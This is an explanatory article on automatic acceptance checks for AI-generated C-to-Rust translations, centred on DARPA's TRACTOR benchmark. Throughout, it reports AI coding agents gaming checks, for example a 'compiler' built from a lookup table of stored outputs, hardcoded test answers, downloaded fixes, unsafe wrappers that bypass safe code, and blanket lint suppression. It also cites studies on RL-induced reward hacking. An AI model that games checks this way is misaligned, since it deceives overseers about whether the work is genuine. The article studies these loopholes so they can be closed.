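# Acceptance checks for AI-generated C-to-Rust translations and the loopholes they leave

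## What a C-to-Rust translation must do, and how a check can be gamed

C-to-Rust translation converts C programs into Rust, a newer language with comparable speed and much stronger protection against memory errors. Operating systems, cryptographic libraries and embedded controllers still depend on decades-old C, which is expensive to rewrite by hand. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach, a program manager at the US defense research agency DARPA, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines. DARPA's *TRACTOR* program aims to automate the work and match the quality of a skilled Rust developer's code. Large language models now do much of the translating, and they produce code faster than anyone can review it, so accepting or rejecting a translation depends largely on automatic checks.

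### Memory safety in C and Rust

C programs access memory through pointers, which hold an address but not the size of the block it points to. The language does not require a check that a read or write stays inside the block. Accessing memory beyond the end of a block, or memory that the program has already freed, is undefined behavior (UB), meaning that the language does not specify what happens. The program may crash, return a plausible wrong answer or leak data. In the Heartbleed bug of 2014, the OpenSSL cryptography library used a length field in an incoming message without checking it, which let attackers read sensitive memory. Roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve memory-safety flaws in C or C++, according to figures Wallach cites.

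The Rust Project's *Meet Safe and Unsafe* explains that Rust is two languages, safe Rust and unsafe Rust. In safe Rust, the compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and how long every reference to it stays valid, and it rejects code that could use memory after freeing it. Safe Rust also checks array indexes against the array's length, and an out-of-range index causes a panic, Rust's controlled stop when a runtime check fails. Unsafe Rust is code marked with the keyword `unsafe`, where the programmer, rather than the compiler, must keep memory access valid. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists only five additional operations that unsafe Rust allows: following raw pointers (C-style addresses without checks), calling unsafe functions (including C functions), implementing unsafe traits, accessing global variables that can change, and reading the fields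 of unions.

The guarantee that matters for translation is that safe Rust cannot cause undefined behavior, whatever the programmer writes. The Rust Project calls this the soundness property. Much of the standard library uses unsafe code internally, so the guarantee depends on people having checked that code by hand. It also does not cover correctness. Safe code may still panic, produce incorrect results, abort or loop forever, according to a chapter of the Rust language reference reproduced in Rustmax's *Behavior not considered unsafe*.

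### How a Rust program comes together

A crate is a Rust package or library, the unit that the compiler builds. Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, reads a crate's manifest file, downloads its dependencies (the other crates it uses) and compiles the crate along with them. A crate may include a build script, usually called `build.rs`, which Cargo compiles and runs before it builds the crate. Projects often use one to compile bundled C code. A procedural macro is Rust code that the compiler runs during compilation to generate more code. Build scripts and procedural macros are ordinary programs, so merely building a crate can run code that its author chose.

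Rust and C code call each other through the foreign function interface (FFI). An extern block in Rust declares functions or variables that exist outside Rust. A Rust library can also export functions under the C ABI, the binary calling convention that C programs use, so it can replace a C library without changes to the programs that call it.

### A small example

Consider a C library function that adds up comma-separated numbers and ignores any other characters:

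```c
#include <stdint.h>

uint32_t sum_csv(const char *buf)
{
    uint32_t total = 0, number = 0;

    for (; *buf != '\0'; buf++) {
        if (*buf == ',') {
            total += number;
            number = 0;
        } else if (*buf >= '0' && *buf <= '9') {
            number = number * 10 + (uint32_t)(*buf - '0');
        }
    }
    return total + number;
}
```

For the text `3,14,25` it returns 42. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, and the loop stops only when it reads one. If a caller passes a four-byte buffer that holds `1,23` and no zero byte, the loop reads past the end of the buffer. If the next byte in memory is zero, the function returns 24. If the next two bytes are `4` and zero, it returns 235. If the loop reaches memory that the process may not read, the program crashes.

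A good safe Rust version looks like this:

```rust
pub fn sum_csv(buf: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    let mut total: u32 = 0;
    let mut number: u32 = 0;

    for &byte in buf {
        match byte {
            0 => break,
            b',' => {
                total = total.wrapping_add(number);
                number = 0;
            }
            b'0'..=b'9' => {
                number = number
                    .wrapping_mul(10)
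                    .wrapping_add(u32::from(byte - b'0'));
            }
            _ => {}
        }
    }
    total.wrapping_add(number)
}
```

The parameter is a slice, `&[u8]`, which consists of a reference to a run of bytes and the run's length. The loop stops at the first zero byte, as in C, or at the end of the slice, so the four-byte buffer always gives 24. The `wrapping_` methods reproduce C's unsigned arithmetic, in which a total that grows too large starts again from zero. A plain `+` would panic on overflow in Cargo's default debug builds and wrap in its default release builds.

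Existing C callers, however, pass a pointer without a length. To replace the C library outright, the Rust crate must export a function with the old signature. That wrapper must search for the zero byte through a raw pointer, which requires unsafe code, and it can't detect a missing terminator any better than the C code could. Some unsafe code at the boundary is therefore legitimate, which makes a blanket ban on it awkward for libraries.

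### Two goals, neither of which implies the other

A translation should behave like the C program and be memory-safe. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, write that "neither is complete without the other", and two extreme translations of `sum_csv` show why. A Rust function that ignores its input and returns 0 is memory-safe but almost always wrong. A literal transcription keeps the raw pointer and advances it byte by byte inside an `unsafe` block. It gives the right sum for every terminated string but, like the C, reads past the end of an unterminated one.

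C2Rust, a rule-based translator, transcribes C literally into Rust and keeps the original's pointers. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, ran it on six interpreters (programs, such as awk, that execute other programs). Its output passed every provided test for four of the six, and 184 of 187 tests for a fifth. Its version of awk passed all 279 tests but contained 2,327 raw-pointer declarations. A check based only on test results would have accepted that version, even though it was little safer than the C.

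The goals can also conflict. When the buffer is unterminated, the C function has no defined behavior to preserve. The safe version gives 24, while a particular run of the C may give 235, so a naive comparison of outputs would count the repair as a failure. Okhravi and colleagues think it is unclear how best to handle such cases, but they rank silently changing a function's meaning as the worst option.

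### Gates, loopholes and false passes

An acceptance gate is the set of automatic checks a translation must pass to count as a success. Each check stands in for a property that is harder to establish. For example, passing a test suite stands in for equal behavior on all inputs, and the absence of the word `unsafe` stands in for memory safety. Gaming means passing a check without having the property it stands in for, intentionally or not, and a loophole is a way of passing that makes this possible. If a gate tested `sum_csv` on five published strings, a translation that stored the five answers in a table would pass. The compiler lint that forbids unsafe code would not catch it, because a table of answers is safe Rust.

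Some false passes are honest errors. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) describes the function `dot_or_dotdot`, which C2Rust had translated as an unsafe function that follows a raw pointer. While trying to tidy the code, C2SaferRust, which reworks C2Rust output with a language model, removed the function's `unsafe` marking. The new version still builds a string from a raw pointer, an unsafe operation that depends on the caller passing a valid one, but callers no longer get any warning. A check that counted unsafe functions would have recorded an improvement.

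Repeated attempts against a visible check are a more systematic way to find loopholes. Most translators run the kind of repair loop that *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) describes. The model proposes Rust code and revises it using the compiler's error messages until it compiles. A further check then compares the Rust with the C program, and any mismatch can go back to the model for another attempt. The loop discards candidates that fail and keeps one that passes. If there is a loophole the model can reach, enough attempts will find it, even without training or bad intent.

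Wang and colleagues measured how much a visible test suite can overstate a translation's correctness. Their system, Reboot, used teams of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents to translate the six interpreters, which run from about 6,000 to 23,000 lines of C, into Rust without `unsafe` blocks. All six translations passed 100% of the tests the agents worked with. On separate suites the agents never saw, pass rates ranged from 62% to 92%. Reboot includes an agent that looks for hardcoded return values and skipped tests, so unfinished work probably explains more of the shortfall than deliberate cheating. Whatever the cause, a gate that used only the visible tests would have accepted all six translations.

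### When the check becomes the training reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces many attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the acceptance check supplies the score, then a loophole in the check can turn from an occasional accident into a habit. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters in this way, on single programs and functions. For each piece of C code the model writes eight translations, each with its reasoning, and training favors those that score above the group's average. The reward is:

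```
reward    = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × reasoning

execution = -1                        if the Rust does not compile
          = -1                        if it passes no test
          = tests passed / all tests  otherwise

reasoning = score from a learned reward model
```

Another language model writes five test inputs for each C function. Luo and colleagues run the original C on those inputs and record its outputs as the correct answers. The reasoning score comes from a model trained to predict how well a line of reasoning did in an earlier search, which scored complete translations by whether they passed the same kind of tests. Both halves of the reward therefore ultimately depend on compilation and a handful of inputs.

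The reward does not account for unsafe code, check for undefined behavior or use held-out inputs, which are inputs the translator never saw while translating. With five terminated strings as tests, the literal unsafe transcription of `sum_csv` and the safe version would both earn the full execution score of 1. A stub that always returned 0 would earn 0.2 if one of the five strings were empty.

Safety enters the method through the training examples, because the prompts for the earlier search included rules such as preferring references to raw pointers. Luo and colleagues measured unsafe code only afterwards. They tested three base models on 100 functions from Huawei and 107 from the Linux kernel, which gives six comparisons between the full method and supervised fine-tuning alone. The share of translations with unsafe code fell in three comparisons and rose in three, in one case from 10% to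 19%. The samples are small, but a mixed result is to be expected when the reward has no term for safety. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that their generated tests may miss corner cases.

*Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with the same omission. One part is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of compiler errors. The other part, which rewards behavior, is usually the pass rate on unit tests. For code from larger projects that the researchers could not run, it is instead a measure of resemblance to a reference translation, so a translation can earn this part without being run.

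### Evidence that coding models game tests

The direct evidence on whether such rewards teach gaming comes from coding tasks other than translation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three models in an environment with a known loophole and then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, gamed HumanEval at a rate of 0.04 before this training and 0.41 after fine-tuning and RL. The loophole in training was overriding the code that checks the answer, but on HumanEval the models hardcoded answers to visible tests, so the behavior that carried over was more general than a single trick.

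*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and pretraining, on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. The model trained with RL from the base model exploited the shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, while the other did so in 0.6%. Their entire post-training differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited the shortcuts in 0% of runs, which suggests that modern training does not inevitably lead to gaming.

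The effect also appears in the training of production models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes agents that were asked to fix a bug and instead downloaded the published fix. A translator could similarly download an existing Rust port of the C library. The port might be excellent Rust, but checking it would not measure the translator's ability.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of search against visible tests. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had a written specification, visible tests that exercised features one at a time, and held-out tests that combined the same features without adding requirements. They measured gaming as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Nearly every configuration scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but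 held-out scores varied widely. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One run closely resembles the table-of-answers translation of `sum_csv`. An agent asked to build a C compiler ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and emitted code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because its visible score was higher.

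Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Far more often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out results "reward hacking". This arguably stretches the term, since such a program is incomplete rather than dishonest, but the wide definition is more useful for an acceptance gate because an incomplete translation that passes does the same damage as a dishonest one.

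*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in software projects. On a related set, letting models resubmit after seeing failures raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut cheating to near zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but models could still cheat in other ways, such as writing special cases for the inputs being tested.

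Translations are easier to test than most programming tasks because the original C program can supply the expected output for any new input. A grader can therefore generate held-out tests almost without limit, but even a large number of tests can miss an entire kind of input. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Rust under human supervision. The compiler passed the entire GCC torture suite of more than 900 programs, but it passed 83.3% of their held-out tests. In nearly all the failures, it accepted invalid C programs instead of rejecting them. The torture suite could not reveal this problem because it covers only valid programs. Similarly, testing `sum_csv` on a thousand random strings, all properly terminated, would leave the unterminated buffer untested.

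## How DARPA's TRACTOR program evaluates translations

DARPA announced TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in July 2024 and started it in June 2025 with six research teams. According to Wallach, their approaches range from mostly machine learning to mostly programming-language research. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes one team's translator, which combines language models with symbolic program analysis, and a companion tool meant to formally verify that the Rust behaves like the C. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports that another team, drawn from four universities, was awarded $5 million.

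MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works for the US government, is the program's independent evaluator. It develops the test programs, the scoring tools and the cloud system that runs the translators. In the Laboratory's September 2026 benchmark report, Okhravi and colleagues list four measures in rough order of importance: functional correctness, safety, performance and idiomaticity (how closely the code follows normal Rust practice).

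TRACTOR scores translations on these measures. It does not ban unsafe code outright, and a translation that consists largely of unsafe code can still earn a perfect correctness score. Anyone who uses the benchmark as an acceptance check has to decide how much unsafe code to allow and where.

### The test programs

The Laboratory groups small C programs into batteries that become harder over time. Some programs come from real projects, and the evaluators wrote the others, by hand or with a language model, to exercise particular features of C.

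Battery 01 mostly contains C that maps easily onto safe Rust, such as pointers into arrays, static variables and simple data structures of fixed size. It leaves out parallel execution and heap memory, which a program requests while running and must later release. Battery 02 adds heap memory, objects that several pointers can modify, function pointers, unions and file access. Rust's ownership rules make several of these hard to express in safe code. The battery also includes a few entries from the Underhanded C Contest, which are written to hide what they do. It still excludes inline assembly and concurrency.

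Most of the programs are short. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) measured a median of 26 lines for the purpose-written programs in Battery 01 and 485 lines for the programs that Battery 02 takes from real code. Their translator, ACTOR, which DARPA funds through TRACTOR, gives a general-purpose coding agent a short prompt and then has it test its translation against the original C.

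Three milestone projects test whether translators can handle complete software:

- Project 00 is a library for Perlin noise, a technique for generating textures in computer graphics. It is small but relies heavily on floating-point arithmetic.
- Project 01 is SPHINCS+, a library for digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. One code base builds in 128 configurations.
- Project 02 is a heavily modified version of libgit2, which provides the functions of the version-control system Git as a library. It has on the order of 100,000 lines.

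The teams received the public test programs six months before the evaluation. The Laboratory kept a second set hidden so that no team could tune its translator to it. The Laboratory has since published both sets and all three projects, so they are weaker evidence about newer translators, whose models may have been trained on them.

### From C source to test result

Each team packages its translator as a container, a self-contained software bundle that the Laboratory can run on Amazon's cloud. The container reads an archive with the C source and the files needed to build it, and writes the Rust translation to separate storage. The archive excludes the test vectors, the stored inputs and expected outputs that the Laboratory uses for scoring.

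Translators that rely on an outside language model can connect to the internet. Because the corpus is now public, they could find the vectors online even when the archive omits them. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should limit the connection to the model provider or at least log it.

A test vector is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with the following fields:

| Field | Contents | Used for |
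|---|---|---|
| `argv` | command-line arguments | executables |
| `stdin` | input to the program | both |
| `env` | environment variables | both |
| `stdout` | expected output | both |
| `stderr` | expected error output | both |
| `rc` | expected return code | executables |
| `lib_state_in` | state to pass into the library | libraries |
| `lib_state_out` | state to expect back | libraries |
| `has_ub` | description of any undefined behavior | both |

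For the example function `sum_csv`, a vector could store the text `3,14,25` in `lib_state_in` and the number 42 in `lib_state_out`. Programs that work with files need a larger format, which adds a setup script, a folder of resources, and an archive of the files that the program should create, change or delete.

A tool called Cando checks individual test vectors. For an executable, it supplies the arguments and input, then compares the output and return code with the stored ones. For a library, it uses a harness written for that test case. The harness loads the compiled library, calls a named function with the stored input state, and compares the resulting state with the expected one. The same harness works for the C and Rust libraries because both must export the same functions under the C ABI.

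A second tool, Test Runner, manages the whole process:

1. It finds the C or Rust projects and builds them, along with their harnesses.
2. It starts Falco, a security tool that records changes to files.
3. It starts a container for each vector, runs the preparation script and calls Cando.
4. It compares the file changes that Falco recorded with the expected ones.
5. It reports the results and any errors.

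Test Runner also runs the vectors against the original C whenever someone proposes a change to the corpus. This catches vectors whose expected answer is wrong, but not vectors that check too little. For instance, a library harness that compared only a return value would accept a translation that corrupted a buffer. Cando can also match output against a pattern instead of an exact string, which helps when floating-point numbers differ in the last digit, but a loose pattern would accept wrong answers.

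### Functional correctness

A translation is functionally correct if it reproduces the C program's observable behavior on every test vector. Okhravi and colleagues call this an empirical standard, limited by how much of the program the vectors cover, and do not claim that it proves equivalence. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) found defects in 26 ACTOR translations that had passed the hidden vectors.

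Under this standard, a translation also fails if it improves on the C program's behavior. In several of ACTOR's failures, the C program silently cut off a long line or stopped at a zero byte, while the Rust processed the whole input. Schesch and Ernst consider the Rust output arguably better, but the tests counted it as wrong. ACTOR's prompt for libraries therefore includes an instruction to reproduce bugs in the C rather than fix them.

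When an input triggers undefined behavior in the C program, the evaluators follow the rule that "C means what LLVM does" (LLVM is the compiler framework behind the C compiler clang). If the C program, compiled with clang on the test machine, always gives the same output for that input, the Rust translation should give that output too.

Under this rule, a safe translation that returned 24 for the unterminated buffer `1,23` would be wrong if the compiled `sum_csv` always returned 235. If the C result varied between runs, the rule would not determine whether the translation was correct.

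The automatic score does not currently enforce this rule on known cases. When the evaluators know that a vector triggers undefined behavior, they describe the behavior in the `has_ub` field, and Cando skips the vector. They assess these cases separately and informally, and they plan to improve automatic detection.

Skipping these vectors is reasonable, since translators would otherwise have to imitate memory corruption, but it also removes the inputs on which a safe translation improves most on the C. If the evaluators flagged every unterminated buffer, only the safety measure would distinguish the literal version of `sum_csv` from the safe one.

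The exclusion also works only when someone notices the undefined behavior. Schesch and Ernst attribute three of ACTOR's failures to undefined behavior in the C code. One program passed the wrong type of variable to the input function `scanf`, another gave the conversion function `atoi` a number outside its range, and a third wrote past the end of an array. Cando skips flagged vectors, so the vectors behind these failures had presumably not been flagged. Automatic detection would also miss some cases. Hassnain had to exclude one program from the corpus by hand because sanitizers, runtime checks inserted by the compiler, missed its reads of stale memory.

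### Safety and the count of unsafe operations

Safety has two parts: how much unsafe code a translation contains, and what the translator did about undefined behavior in the original.

For the first part, the Laboratory modified the Rust compiler to report every operation that requires an unsafe context, such as dereferencing a raw pointer or using inline assembly. Okhravi and colleagues call this a semantic measure because it depends on what the code does rather than on where the word `unsafe` appears.

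Counting `unsafe` blocks would be less useful, because one block can contain a single pointer access or an entire program. A careful developer who puts each risky operation in its own small block, with a comment justifying it, would score worse than one who wraps everything in a single block.

The percentage of unsafe code can also mislead, because translators produce different amounts of code for the same programs. On the Battery 01 programs taken from real projects, Schesch and Ernst report that 33% of C2Rust's output is unsafe, against 38% of ACTOR's. But C2Rust produced about 9,000 lines and ACTOR about 3,000, so C2Rust's output contains roughly 3,000 unsafe lines and ACTOR's roughly 1,100.

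#### Why libraries need unsafe code

The test corpus treats libraries, whose names end in `_lib`, differently from executables. An executable communicates through its arguments, input, output and files, so the translator can redesign all of its functions. A library must keep the function names and signatures that its C callers use, including any raw pointers, so its exported functions usually need some unsafe code.

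In a good translation, this code forms a thin layer. If the safe Rust version of `sum_csv` is renamed `sum_bytes`, the exported function can look like this:

```rust
use std::ffi::{c_char, CStr};

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum_csv(buf: *const c_char) -> u32 {
    // SAFETY: the caller must pass a valid, zero-terminated string.
    let text = unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(buf) };
    sum_bytes(text.to_bytes())
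}
```

The first attribute preserves the function's name so that C programs can find it. This spelling requires Rust 1.82 or later. The body contains one unsafe operation, the call to `CStr::from_ptr`, which searches for the terminating zero. A literal transcription of the C loop would contain six unsafe operations: five reads through the raw pointer and one call to advance it. Both versions could use a single `unsafe` block, so counting blocks would not distinguish them.

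ACTOR's translations of the TRACTOR corpus are 50% unsafe, compared with 1% on CRUST-Bench, a collection of C projects that come with Rust interfaces and need no C-compatible exports. Schesch and Ernst identify the C interface as the main cause of this gap, though the programs also differ, which may explain part of it.

A translator must preserve the library's C interface. When reworking C2Rust's output, C2SaferRust sometimes replaced raw pointers in exported signatures with slices, which made the code safer but left the test harness unable to link to it. When Schesch and Ernst translated the libraries with ACTOR's prompt for executables, only 4 of 149 passed, because the agent wrote Rust that C programs could not call.

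A strict ban on unsafe code would be much more reasonable for executables than for libraries, although the evaluators note that some executables may have legitimate uses for unsafe code.

#### A wrapper that never called the safe function

The evaluators note that the semantic count cannot show whether an unsafe operation was necessary. Some unsafe wrappers only convert C types and call a safe function, while others contain part of the program's logic. Okhravi and colleagues say that telling the two apart takes higher-level reasoning and cannot be automated.

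In at least one case, a team's translation contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that reimplemented all of the safe function's logic instead of calling it. C callers, and therefore the tests, reached only the unsafe implementation.

The translation could pass every test vector while its safe code did nothing. The unused function would even improve some safety statistics, because its safe lines lower the percentage of unsafe code. The semantic count is harder to manipulate this way, since unused safe code does not reduce the number of unsafe operations. The count also rises if the duplicated logic works through raw pointers, as in a literal version of `sum_csv`. But an evaluator cannot tell from the count alone that the safe function is unused.

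A partial automatic check seems possible. A coverage tool, which records the code that runs during a test, would show that the safe function never ran. It would not catch a wrapper that called the safe function and ignored its result, so someone would still need to read the wrapper.

#### How translators handle undefined behavior

The second part of the safety assessment focuses on memory errors that attackers could exploit. The evaluators check whether the translator recognized the error, whether it kept or changed the program's behavior, and whether it produced safe or unsafe code. A translation that preserves the error at least matches the original. Explicit error handling or safe Rust's runtime checks can stop the program before it corrupts memory. How to score a panic when the C program would have continued is a separate question.

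### Performance

The Laboratory measures translation speed in thousands of lines of C per hour, including the time needed to set up the cloud job. It also compares the translated programs' running time and memory use with those of the C programs. A benchmarking script does warm-up runs and then runs the tests in random order, so that cached data and test order do not favor one translator.

These measures mainly guard against translations that are safe and correct but run too slowly or use too much memory to replace the C code, so they have little direct bearing on gaming.

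### Idiomaticity and hidden warnings

The automatic part of the idiomaticity assessment counts compiler warnings and findings from Clippy, Rust's standard tool for spotting suspicious or unidiomatic code. The Clippy findings come from five groups of checks: correctness, suspicious code, complexity, performance and style. Another tool measures the average number of paths through each function, as a rough indicator of readability.

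Developers can switch off a lint with an `allow` attribute, and sometimes they should. In one example from the benchmark report, a translation defines π as a long decimal number. Clippy recommends Rust's built-in constant, but the translation has to reproduce the C program's arithmetic exactly, so the developer switches off that lint for that line and explains why in a comment.

The evaluators also found translations that switched off lints across a whole project. The automatic measure cannot distinguish this from a justified exception, so overusing `allow` attributes improves the score without improving the code. Okhravi and colleagues acknowledge that translators can game the measure this way, and they plan to improve it.

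Blanket `allow` attributes are not necessarily an attempt to deceive. C2Rust routinely adds them, and its translation of a "Hello World" program starts by turning off seven kinds of compiler warning. A grader could remove all `allow` attributes from a copy of the translation and rerun the tools. This would also bring back warnings for justified exceptions, but a reviewer could check those individually.

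#### What the manual review catches

Human reviewers also score each translation from 1 to 5 on six aspects: project structure, ownership and data flow, error handling and unsafe code, types and abstractions, control flow, and the interface and its documentation. The evaluators recommend that reviewers first study the C code and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it. The reviewers then score independently, give specific reasons from the code, and discuss large disagreements.

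The manual review accounts for blanket `allow` attributes, which addresses the weakness in the lint count. It is less certain to catch the duplicated wrapper. The criteria penalize raw pointers where references would work, and undocumented unsafe code beyond what the C interface needs, so a reviewer who notices the duplication should lower the score. But no criterion specifically covers whether an exported function calls the safe one. The compiler's unused-code warning may be a clue, unless the safe function is public or a blanket attribute has turned the warning off.

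One rule in the manual rubric resembles a gate, although it lowers one of six idiomaticity scores rather than rejecting the translation. Any Clippy finding in the correctness or suspicious group limits the score for error handling and unsafe code to 2 until someone resolves it, and evidence of undefined behavior from a separate analysis tool limits that score to 1. The rule depends partly on Clippy findings that an `allow` attribute can hide, which is another reason to rerun Clippy without those attributes.

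### Results on Battery 01

The benchmark report by Okhravi and colleagues does not include scores, but the Laboratory posts the teams' results on its TRACTOR website. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the first evaluation, which covered 150 programs in Battery 01. The six teams' translators passed 82.2% of the programs on average, with a range of 48.0% to 98.7%. Wallach thought it was too early to name winners from this round.

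Farrukh and colleagues then tried their own translator, ORBIT, on 13 of the 15 programs that the teams failed most often. ORBIT divides a C project into functions, uses coding agents to translate them in order of dependency, and checks the agents' work with ordinary software. ORBIT had no access to the official test vectors during translation, so the researchers wrote some initial tests by hand.

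ORBIT passed every official vector for 9 of the 13 programs. Between two and four of the six teams had passed each of them. This suggests that ORBIT is competitive on difficult cases, but Farrukh and colleagues could not rank it among the teams because they did not have each team's results by program.

ORBIT did better on executables than on libraries, passing four of five executables and five of eight libraries. It passed all vectors for an executable called `030_int_underflow` and none for the library with the same name. Farrukh and colleagues, who designed ORBIT to avoid calls between C and Rust, attribute its weaker library results to the harness's strict requirements for the C interface.

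Some failures came from small differences between C and Rust functions that appear to do the same thing:

- In `contrast_ratio_lib`, the C function `pow` calculates with 64-bit numbers, even when the program supplies 32-bit ones. ORBIT chose a Rust function that calculates with 32 bits. Some results differed slightly, and the translation passed 62.5% of the vectors.
- In `002_stdin_echo`, the C function `fputs` stops at the first zero byte, while the Rust function `write_all` continues to the end of the data. The translation passed 75% of the vectors.

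Farrukh and colleagues also found that agents could pass simple completeness checks without finishing the work. ORBIT starts with placeholder functions marked `unimplemented!()`. Some agents replaced the marker with only a TODO comment, so ORBIT now checks for both.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a coding agent LTRE, a 1,212-line C program from CRUST-Bench, without ORBIT's step-by-step process. The agent's translation compiled and passed its Rust tests, but it fully implemented only 64.4% of the functions and had 12 tests, compared with about 450 test cases in the original. An acceptance check that relied on the translator's own tests would have passed it. TRACTOR avoids this problem by supplying its own test vectors.

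### How much the correctness score depends on the test set

Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR and several other translators on a version of the TRACTOR corpus with 338 cases. They count each of the 128 SPHINCS+ configurations as a separate case. The table compares C2Rust with ACTOR running on Kiro, a commercial coding agent.

| Test set | Cases | C2Rust passed | C2Rust unsafe | ACTOR passed | ACTOR unsafe |
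|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Battery 01, synthetic | 85 | 85 | 57% | 85 | 15% |
| Battery 01, from real code | 38 | 38 | 33% | 38 | 38% |
| Battery 02, synthetic | 42 | 38 | 76% | 31 | 31% |
| Battery 02, from real code | 44 | 42 | 76% | 42 | 67% |
| Project 00 | 1 | 1 | 31% | 1 | 0% |
| Project 01 (SPHINCS+) | 128 | 0 | 73% | 128 | 64% |
| Total | 338 | 204 | 70% | 325 | 50% |

ACTOR's lead in the total comes entirely from SPHINCS+. C2Rust failed all 128 SPHINCS+ configurations because two source files declare a function with the same name but different return types, and C2Rust copied both declarations. Of the other 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR passed 197. So on most of the benchmark, a literal and largely unsafe transcription does at least as well on correctness as a leading AI translator.

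SPHINCS+ is still a valuable test. A small error anywhere in the calculation usually changes the final signature, so even a few vectors can expose it. ACTOR passed 36 of 128 configurations without the step in which the agent tests its own translation, and all 128 with it.

### Results on Battery 02 and libgit2

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports Intel's results on 80 Battery 02 projects, 68 of them libraries. Intel's translator keeps the main translation in safe Rust and generates separate unsafe wrappers for C callers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 projects fully passed, or 75 when the translator could use test results to revise its work. With GPT-5.4, test feedback raised the number from 63 to 70. If the same tests supplied both the feedback and the final score, some of the improvement may not carry over to other inputs.

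The teams' results differed more clearly on the much larger libgit2. According to Schesch and Ernst, the evaluators ran six translators on it and reported that only ACTOR produced a nearly correct translation. ACTOR also received the highest idiomaticity score, 4.2 out of 5, and the next best score was 3.6.

Intel's translation of a related program shows that compiling without unsafe code is weak evidence that a translation of this size works. Arvinte and Cornelius translated libgit2's example command-line program, about 112,000 lines of C, without using its tests. The Rust compiled with unsafe code forbidden in every module. The `git help` command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately, partly because the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. Several file operations were only stubs.

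A developer working with a coding agent spent about eight hours and $6.50 in model costs repairing the translation until `git blame` produced exactly the right output on Git's own repository. The unrepaired translation was a useful starting point, but it would have passed a check that required only successful compilation and no unsafe code.

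## Forbidding unsafe code in the compiler

The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes the Rust compiler reject code that uses `unsafe`. This is one of the easiest acceptance checks to run because it needs no tests, and it also covers code that no test reaches. Its value depends on where the ban applies, which constructs the compiler counts as unsafe, and what the code outside the ban does.

### Lint levels

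`unsafe_code` is a lint that the compiler leaves off by default. Rust's *Lint Levels* describes six settings for any lint:

| Level | Effect on matching code | Can code inside the crate relax it? |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | none | yes |
| `expect` | none, but a warning if nothing matches | yes |
| `warn` | warning | yes |
| `deny` | error | yes |
| `forbid` | error | no |
| `force-warn` | warning, set only by a compiler flag | no |

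If a crate sets `#![deny(unsafe_code)]`, a translator can still write `#[allow(unsafe_code)]` above a function that contains unsafe code, and the compiler will accept it. Setting `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` prevents this by making the `allow` attribute an error, as Rust's *Error code E0453* explains.

A grader can also impose the ban without editing the translation, by passing the compiler flag `-F unsafe_code`. The `-D` flag, which sets the lint to `deny`, is too weak because attributes in the source can override it.

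The compiler flags `--cap-lints` and `--force-warn` override `forbid`. The first sets a maximum level for all lints, and the second turns a chosen lint into a warning. Cargo caps lints when it compiles downloaded dependencies, so the ban does not apply to them. A submission can also include a Cargo configuration file with its own compiler flags, so the grader should discard submitted flags and supply its own. To confirm that the ban is active, the grader can add an empty `unsafe` block to a copy of each crate and check that the build fails.

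### Where the ban applies

The `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` attribute covers every module in a crate if it is at the top of the crate's root file. At the top of a module, it covers only that module and any nested inside it. It never extends to another crate, even one in the same package. A package often contains a library and a command-line program, which are separate crates with separate root files, so a ban in the library's `lib.rs` does not cover the program's `main.rs`.

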